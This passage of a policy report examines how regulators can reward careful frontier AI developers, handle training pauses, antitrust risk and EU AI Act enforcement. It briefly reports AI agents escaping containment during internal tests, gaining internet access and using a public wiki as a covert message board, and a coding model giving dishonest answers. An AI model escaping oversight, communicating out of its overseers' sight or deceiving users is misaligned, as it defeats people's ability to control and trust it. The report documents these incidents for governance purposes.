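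The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing for them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments came six months later. It is unclear from the dates whether recruits or governments had more influence. Amodei is also describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't count the practices that rivals adopted or ignored.

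Reputation works best on what outsiders can see. A company could gain credit with recruits for publishing a framework even if it skipped tests, because almost no one would know. Similarly, in the chemical industry, outsiders could see whether a company belonged to Responsible Care much more easily than they could see its plants' emissions. A copied framework may also contain weaker promises than the original, which is consistent with the low scores developers received for their Seoul frameworks.

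Standard public grades can strengthen the effect. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and customers favoured restaurants with better grades. They also found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later traced that result to an earlier salmonella outbreak and found no clear health benefit. A grade that measures the wrong things can therefore change what customers buy without making them safer.

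### How much the markets could supply

The table estimates how much each mechanism adds to b + s each year for the illustrative developer. All figures are illustrative. The favourable column applies if a public rule supports each mechanism, and the cautious one applies if support is roughly what exists in the United States now, plus one small safe harbour.

| Mechanism | Cautious | Favourable | Assumption in the favourable case |
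|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion | A careless outsider expects $1 billion more in damages, and a safe harbour saves a compliant firm $0.5 billion |
| Insurance | 0 | $0.1 billion | Cover is compulsory, and careful firms pay lower premiums |
| Purchasing | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | Public bodies and their contractors make up 4% of sales |
| Certification | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | Private customers worth another 2% of sales insist on a certificate |
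| Reputation | 0 | $0.2 billion | Recruits accept 4% less from a careful firm with a $5 billion payroll |
| Total | $0.4 billion | $2.9 billion | |

Even the favourable total is $0.3 billion short of the $3.2 billion needed, although extra inspections of outsiders could make up the difference. In the cautious case, the markets supply only about an eighth of the $3.2 billion. A hostile buyer could then cancel the whole benefit, because losing 2% of sales would cost the developer as much as all five mechanisms are worth. Liability provides more than half of the favourable total, which suggests that a legislature with limited time should begin with the rules on who can sue and what a developer has to prove.

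Rewards can also deter cheating if developers lose them when they cheat. In the favourable case, the safe harbour, public contracts and certificate are together worth $1.6 billion a year. If a regulator could withdraw all three for three years, a developer in breach would lose $4.8 billion, and the fine needed to deter the illustrative developer would fall from $10.7 billion to $5.9 billion, before counting the extra damages a careless developer might owe.

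## Keep compliant firms from losing ground

A safety law can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if it takes effect late or exempts some competitors, because the developer holds back while its rivals don't have to. Two pauses in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of what a firm loses through such restraint and what the restraint achieves.

### What one firm's restraint costs and achieves

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely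 more than a few months apart. At $50 million a day, six weeks would cost the illustrative developer $2.1 billion.

The delay gives the rest of the world much less extra time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026), though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues. It also excludes the delay's main purpose, which is to improve security so that the weights are harder to steal whenever dangerous capabilities arrive.

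As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a rule that its staff wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A short wait after every model could therefore delay dangerous capabilities more than a single long pause in pretraining. Both estimates are very uncertain.

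OpenAI's pause was shorter but covered more of its work. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Both cases show that a leading developer will sometimes stop work without a legal order. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for stopping, at least at first. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

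Neither case shows how competitors respond. OpenAI stopped after a containment failure, so it may have had no safe way to continue, and its rivals had no such failure to fix. Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, too recently for a response to be visible. Developers don't publish their training schedules, so a rival could speed up or slow down without outsiders noticing.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay itself either. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a sham. A regulator could settle the question by requiring developers to record when large training runs start and stop, and could use the same records to see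 how rivals respond.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic has said that a pause by one firm "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

### A 60-day wait for two developers or for three

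Amodei wants the law to make frontier developers wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. How much this hurts a careful firm depends on who else has to wait.

Suppose three developers are competing. A finishes a new model on day 0, B on day 30 and C on day 45. Each then uses its new model to help build the next, which takes 120 days. The law makes a developer wait 60 days before it starts building the next model.

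| Who has to wait | A's next model | B's next model | C's next model | A's position against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 165 | 45 days ahead |
| A and B | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 165 | 15 days behind |
| All three | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 225 | 45 days ahead |

If C is exempt, A loses 60 days relative to C and falls from first place to second. After one more generation, A would be 75 days behind C. The public also gets less protection, because the first of the new models arrives on day 165 instead of day 180.

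When all three wait, A keeps its 45-day lead. Suppose that, of the $3 billion in income A loses in a 60-day delay, two-thirds goes to rivals that release first, and A would lose the other third even if everyone waited. A then loses only $1 billion when all three wait.

But the reward for cheating doesn't fall. If A secretly skipped the wait while B and C complied, A would still gain the full $3 billion, so the penalty has to stay at about $10.7 billion.

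The example assumes that developers do nothing while they wait. In practice they would keep working with their older models. If they worked at half speed, the wait would delay them by 30 days, and A would still be 15 days ahead of an exempt C.

### When the duties begin and whom they cover

The simplest rule is one start date for every developer. The law should cover every model in use after that date, with a few months' grace for testing older ones. If it covered only models trained after 1 March, for example, it would encourage every developer to rush training in February to avoid the duties, and careful firms would be the least willing to do so.

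The later a law takes effect, the longer careful firms act alone. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the illustrative developer did its safety work voluntarily during that time, at $3 billion a year, it would give up about $4.5 billion before the law required its rivals to do the same work.

Under a participation threshold, the duties begin only once developers with enough of the market have joined. This suits voluntary agreements, where nobody can compel outsiders to join. Anthropic has informally offered something similar, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In the earlier example where membership becomes more valuable as coverage grows, joining is worthwhile only once the scheme covers 65% of frontier capacity. If the duties began at 65%, early members would not have to meet them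 before membership was worthwhile.

But a threshold also gives large developers a veto. At 65%, a developer with more than 35% of capacity could block the scheme or demand concessions for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had this problem because it needed the support of countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused in 2001, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which didn't ratify it until 2004. Legislators can avoid this by setting a date when the duties begin, regardless of coverage.

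Coverage also depends on how the law defines a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the company has more than $500 million of AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which SB 53 exempts from having to publish a framework. A start-up below both figures would still be exempt, no matter how dangerous its model was.

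A waiting period needs a careful definition of which models trigger it. Anthropic's own wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If a law copied that wording, A would wait with each new model while B and C caught up without stopping. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", but a developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Lifland found that even if the wait covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

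A regulator could deal with both problems by applying the wait to every model above a fixed level of capability and adding up small improvements since the last wait. The rule should also stop a follower from renting the leader's new model for research that the leader can't yet do itself.

Temporary relief helps a firm that is trying to comply but can't do so in time, perhaps because every qualified auditor is busy. For the EU code's first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Relief is dangerous if it lets a developer sell an untested model. Thirty days of early sales would be worth $1.5 billion to the illustrative developer, so it might not try hard to find an auditor. The regulator should extend the deadline and waive the fine, but keep the model off the market until it passes. It should also publish each grant of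 relief with an expiry date, so competitors can object.

A careful firm can also lose ground by disclosing its safety work. Suppose A has to publish detailed test results, and B uses them to finish its next model 20 days sooner. A's lead over B falls from 30 days to 10, which gives A a reason to test less or write vaguer reports. Confidentiality removes that reason, but it can hide a breach or a weak standard. The regulator could immediately publish which tests a model passed or failed, and keep the technical details confidential for six months unless rivals need them to fix the same flaw.

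### When rivals agree to slow down

Instead of relying on a mandate, developers could agree among themselves to wait, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. A few kinds are illegal whatever the motive, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as one of these, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

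Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead acknowledges that courts might be more lenient about AI, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who have no dealings with the companies.

The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once told, pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. The table follows Felstead's assessment of several versions of the scheme, together with a pause required by law.

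| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer has a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one firm's failed test still halts another firm's work |
| The developers sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
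| A statute requires every developer to pause | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Commitments, verification and penalties would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, which would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown*).

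Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei said certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

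Public support for the same goal doesn't prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must allege more than parallel conduct. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, although the companies may have discussed safety research without agreeing on a pace. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a defendant that loses pays triple damages, which would be $3 billion if subscribers proved $1 billion of harm.

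Informal government support wouldn't protect companies that coordinate their release dates from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore gives AI companies little protection. A law requiring developers to wait would largely remove the risk, and would also bind those that had refused to join an agreement.

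A statutory exemption would permit an agreement without requiring anyone to join it, so C could carry on while A and B paused. The Defense Production Act is a possible model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises.

Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would be quicker. In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department can also tell firms, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. But neither guidance nor a letter would stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

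Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an exemption, since the combination could protect them from challengers (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. These objections are weaker against a statutory duty, because public officials would decide how long everyone waits.

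### What the employees and Amodei asked for

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the groundwork should start early, because it would be too late once the tools were needed.

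In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how alignment fails.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

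1. Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the initial 60 to 90 days substantially.
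5. Developers can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let states set stricter rules in most areas and wouldn't let a company escape liability merely by complying with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The fifth principle depends most on judgement, because officials would have to decide whether safety had kept up with capability. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than safety, but the form of the cap would affect competition. The same absolute cap on every firm would restrain the largest developer most, while limiting each firm to the same share of its own computing power would preserve the largest firm's advantage.

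### Who gains when everyone slows down

Anthropic is among the leaders, so a rule that slows everyone equally could help it stay there. Suppose C works faster than A and gains 15 days with each generation of models. C catches up after three generations, which takes 360 days without the waiting period and 540 days with it, so the law would keep A in front for six more months. A regulator could reduce this advantage by shortening the wait for any developer that produces convincing safety evidence early. A follower could then still gain ground by being better at safety work.

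In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they became inconvenient. Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them. He compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He adds that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there.

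Karpf wrote in September, and the November principles address part of his criticism. They would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models. His objection to companies shaping their own regulation still stands, since Anthropic was circulating its much weaker draft bill only a month earlier.

Other critics think the proposals are too mild. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by competing to lead on safety, is also racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

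Critics who think the wait is too short and those who distrust Anthropic's motives both have reason to want a public agency to decide how long the wait lasts. The fourth principle lets an agency extend the wait, but the agency will need its own tests to decide when to do so. If it relies on the developers' tests, the developers will still largely control the pace.

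## Deal with a developer that refuses to sign

Refusing to sign a voluntary commitment is legal, so a regulator can't punish a developer for that alone. But it can make sure that a developer that refuses still has to meet every safety duty. The European Union does this by pairing a voluntary code with a binding law. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only one of its three chapters, yet both have the same legal duties as the developers that signed all of it.

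### What the law requires and what signing changes

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, to test the models, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control among the systemic risks.

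The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, but the code supplies much of the missing detail. Developers can follow its transparency and copyright chapters to satisfy Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to satisfy Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

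Signing changes how a developer shows that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's AI Office will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. A non-signatory has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. The Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, which may help signatories a little. But a signatory that neglects its legal duties is still in breach.

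### What Meta and xAI objected to

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. His two main complaints were that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports that he also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to delay the Act, and that he warned that "over-reach" would hold back frontier models in Europe.

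The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reports that the Commission replied that the code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark". A spokesperson added that companies choosing another route risked closer scrutiny.

xAI took a middle course two weeks later. It signed the safety and security chapter, but said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach (The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). The Commission's answer, in its list of signatories, is that xAI has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

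By September 2026 the European code had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon would stay out of the White House accord, while Meta rejected the code but joined the accord. In July 2026 Meta did sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026).

### Reasonable refusal and evasion

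Meta had a point that the code goes beyond the AI Act. The Act's preamble allows developers to use internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, whereas the code's safety chapter calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signatories to the copyright chapter also commit to setting up a contact point for complaints from rights holders, which Article 53 doesn't mention. The Commission could answer that both measures are sensible ways to meet a broad legal duty, but a developer could reject them and still obey the law.

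Suppose signing would subject the illustrative developer's next model to an outside evaluation that delays it by ten days, at a cost of $50 million a day, but would save the developer $50 million in paperwork and inspections. Signing then costs it $450 million more than refusing. The $3 billion cost of two months of safety work doesn't affect this choice, because the law requires that work either way. A developer that intends to comply could therefore refuse to sign for ordinary business reasons.

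A developer that planned to skip the two months of work might issue exactly the same statement as an honest one. The regulator has to look at what the developer does next:

- An honest objector can name the measure it rejects and the legal text that the measure exceeds. Kaplan's statement identified no particular measure. xAI at least singled out the copyright provisions.
- It offers a substitute aimed at the same danger. Replacing outside evaluators with a separate internal team might qualify if the team runs the full two months of tests. Cutting the tests to two weeks would not.
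- It lets the regulator see the original results and repeat some of the tests.
- Its position is consistent with what it accepts elsewhere. Meta promised in the White House accord to hire an external auditor, so it would struggle to argue that outside checks are unworkable, although it could still object to the European details.

A developer may fail one of these tests for an innocent reason, such as having a cautious lawyer who won't put objections in writing, but refusing to show test results is harder to excuse.

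Developers that sign also need checking. Within weeks of agreeing to the safety chapter, xAI released a coding model that gave dishonest answers more often than the company's own safety framework allowed.

### The procedure since August 2026

The table shows the usual order in which the Commission can use its enforcement powers. It is based on the law and on *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the powers.

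| Step | What the Commission can do | What happens if the developer resists |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Ask for documents and explanations | It can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Access to the model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | It can be fined for withholding access |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to meet a neglected duty or reduce a risk | It can be fined for not carrying them out |
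| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | It can be fined for not carrying them out |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice |

If a developer doesn't answer the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second one, and the developer then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before ordering corrective measures, the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer its own commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding, so a developer that refused to sign the code could end up bound by commitments written specifically for it.

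The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including source code and model weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests to prepare for.

Before the Commission fines a developer, it sends preliminary findings, and the developer gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

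This procedure is too slow to stop a profitable release. If each of the five steps took a month, the illustrative developer would have collected its $3 billion gain three months before the procedure ended, and the maximum fine would recover only half of it. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the regulation lets the Commission act faster and keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens proceedings. But the 2024 text of the Act doesn't expressly mention such interim measures against model developers, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not given it.

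### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office had trouble getting information while cooperation was optional. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had shared information readily but larger ones had hesitated, even over the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to meet its three chapters in another way. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies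 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions concerned copyright. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release.

The requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the AI Office informally. This fits the Commission's warning that non-signatories would get more questions, although some of these companies could be signatories. The Commission didn't name the recipients, and Meta didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the office has treated Meta more strictly than the signatories.

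The most visible pressure has been on two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that both had received requests for information. The AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

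Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that it regulates models placed on the EU market, while some of the agents escaped during internal tests. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's compliance with that rule may be easier to judge. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and Cornelißen cites a press report that its leaders had known for weeks. The Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI's report arrived.

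A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But as of late November, there were no reports that it had opened formal proceedings against any developer, signatory or not. That month, three advocacy groups asked EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims about computing use and test results itself, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies declare.

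Meta's case may soon show more clearly how the EU treats a non-signatory. On 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its AI agent, Muse (Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). A 2026 amendment gave the AI Office direct charge of products that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside very large online platforms. The office can inspect these products, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Rijo puts the daily penalty at 5%. If that means 5% of average daily turnover, as in the EU's law on online platforms, the illustrative developer would pay about $7 million a day and gain $50 million a day from an early release.

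The office probably has enough staff to ask questions but not to test every important model. Before its powers took effect, it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If a thorough evaluation took eight people three months, 40 people working on nothing else could complete 20 a year. Six developers that each released a model every three months would produce 24 models a year.

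Outside help narrows the gap, since the office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

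### Four ways to treat a non-signatory

The most permissive policy is to accept equivalent proof, which lets a developer use any method that protects the public as well as the code does. This allows better methods, but the regulator has to judge each one, and "equivalent" is vague and hard to defend in court. If the regulator rejects a developer's method, the developer can sue, arguing that the regulator has treated a voluntary code as law. The policy is failing if the substitutes are consistently cheaper than following the code. If the code required $3 billion of safety work and an outsider could satisfy the regulator with $2 billion, every signatory could save $1 billion by leaving.

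A regulator can shift the burden of proof by making the code the default, so that a developer has to follow it, whether or not it signed, unless it shows another adequate way to meet its legal duties. This suits a regulator with few staff, because it has a definite standard to apply and developers don't benefit from staying silent. The legal risk is greater, because the default may impose measures that no legislature approved. The AI Act lets the Commission give an approved code "general validity" in the EU, but doesn't clearly say that this would bind a company that refused to sign. A legislature could remove the doubt by writing the default into the law and limiting it to measures that the law's duties support.

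Britain has long applied a version of this rule to listed companies, which have to follow a corporate governance code or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot and colleagues found in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010) that companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. Stock phrases in developers' gap analyses would be a warning sign that the developers are doing the same.

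Either policy can be combined with more frequent inspections of outsiders. The inconvenience alone won't persuade anyone to sign. If each extra inspection cost the illustrative developer $20 million, ten a year would add $0.2 billion to the burden on outsiders, compared with the $3.2 billion needed in the earlier example. Inspections matter more because they find breaches, which raises the chance of punishment. Doubling that chance roughly halves the penalty needed to deter cheating.

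The regulator has to justify the extra inspections on the grounds that it lacks information about the outsider, since a court could strike them down as retaliation for a lawful refusal. That justification no longer applies once the outsider has supplied the same evidence as a signatory. Extra inspections of outsiders also leave fewer inspectors for signatories. The policy is failing if inspectors find no more breaches among outsiders than among signatories, or if serious incidents keep coming from signatories. Given the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the second of these signs deserves attention in Europe.

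The strictest choice is to make membership compulsory. American law requires most securities brokers that deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. From the 1960s until 1983, brokers could instead stay outside the industry's association and be regulated directly by the commission, much as Meta deals directly with the AI Office. Congress then abolished that option, which had required the commission to run a second system of supervision.

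If membership is compulsory, a developer can refuse only by leaving the business. Compulsory membership also gives a private body public power, which courts limit. In 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. In Europe, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice restricts the transfer of discretionary powers to private bodies.

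The small number of frontier developers also weakens the comparison with brokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm dominates it, whereas an association of frontier developers might have six or ten members, each judging its closest rivals. Mild penalties for the largest members, or rules that mostly burden the smallest, would show that the association was failing. Compulsory membership also adds little where a law already binds every developer, as in the EU. Elsewhere, the legislature would have to pass a law to create the association, and could just as well impose the safety duties directly.

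The best approach for the EU is probably to use the code as the default, give developers a real chance to prove compliance another way, and base inspections on how dangerous the model is and how good the evidence is, not on whether the developer signed.

### From a refusal to a restriction on sales

A regulator should begin when a developer refuses to sign, without waiting for its next model, so that it can settle most questions before a release. It could proceed as follows:

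1. Within 30 days of refusing, the developer lists each measure it rejects, gives its reasons and describes a substitute. If it doesn't reply, the regulator goes straight to a formal request for information.
2. The regulator checks whether any of the rejected measures go beyond the law. It drops those measures for this developer and tells signatories that they are optional too, so that nobody gains an advantage by refusing.
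3. It decides within another 30 days whether the remaining substitutes protect the public as well as the code. If they do, it accepts them in writing until the developer's next major model, and inspects the developer no more often than a comparable signatory.
4. If a substitute is missing or unconvincing, the regulator formally requests the test records and allows three weeks for an answer.
5. If the records are incomplete or don't settle the matter, evaluators test the model themselves. The developer can correct factual errors in their findings before the regulator acts on them.
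6. If the evaluators confirm a gap, the regulator sets a deadline for closing it and makes the developer's promises binding. It also fines the developer for any legally required work that it deliberately skipped.
7. If the developer misses the deadline or refuses access, the regulator stops new sales of the model and of any successor with the same gap. Sales resume once the developer has passed the missing tests.

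If the regulator has evidence of an immediate and severe danger, it should restrict sales before carrying out the other steps. The developer should get a prompt court hearing.

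## Deal with a developer that withdraws or weakens its promise

A developer can get out of a safety promise in four ways. It can announce that it is leaving, rewrite the promise to demand less, use an exception already in the text, or quietly stop doing what it promised. Gallagher describes a pattern of AI companies getting out of commitments that conflict with releasing a model, though not always in the same way. These four acts need different responses because they differ in how much the public learns and in whether the developer has broken a rule.

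| Act | What the public learns | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving openly | That the promise ends, and when | Enforce a notice period, then hold the developer to the legal minimum |
| Rewriting the promise | The new text, if somebody compares it with the old | Keep the old text in force for models already in training |
| Using an escape clause | Only what the clause makes the developer disclose | Check the clause's conditions and set an end date |
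| Quietly ceasing to comply | Nothing, unless somebody finds out | Investigate and punish the breach |

Cheating secretly should cost a developer more than leaving openly. With a $15 billion penalty for cheating and the usual detection rates, the illustrative developer expects to lose $4.5 billion if it cheats and $3.3 billion if it complies, including the risk of a false sanction. If leaving costs less than $3.3 billion, counting the lost benefits of membership, the developer will leave. If leaving costs more than $4.5 billion, a developer that can no longer bear the promise will cheat in secret, and the regulator may never learn of the problem.

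### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

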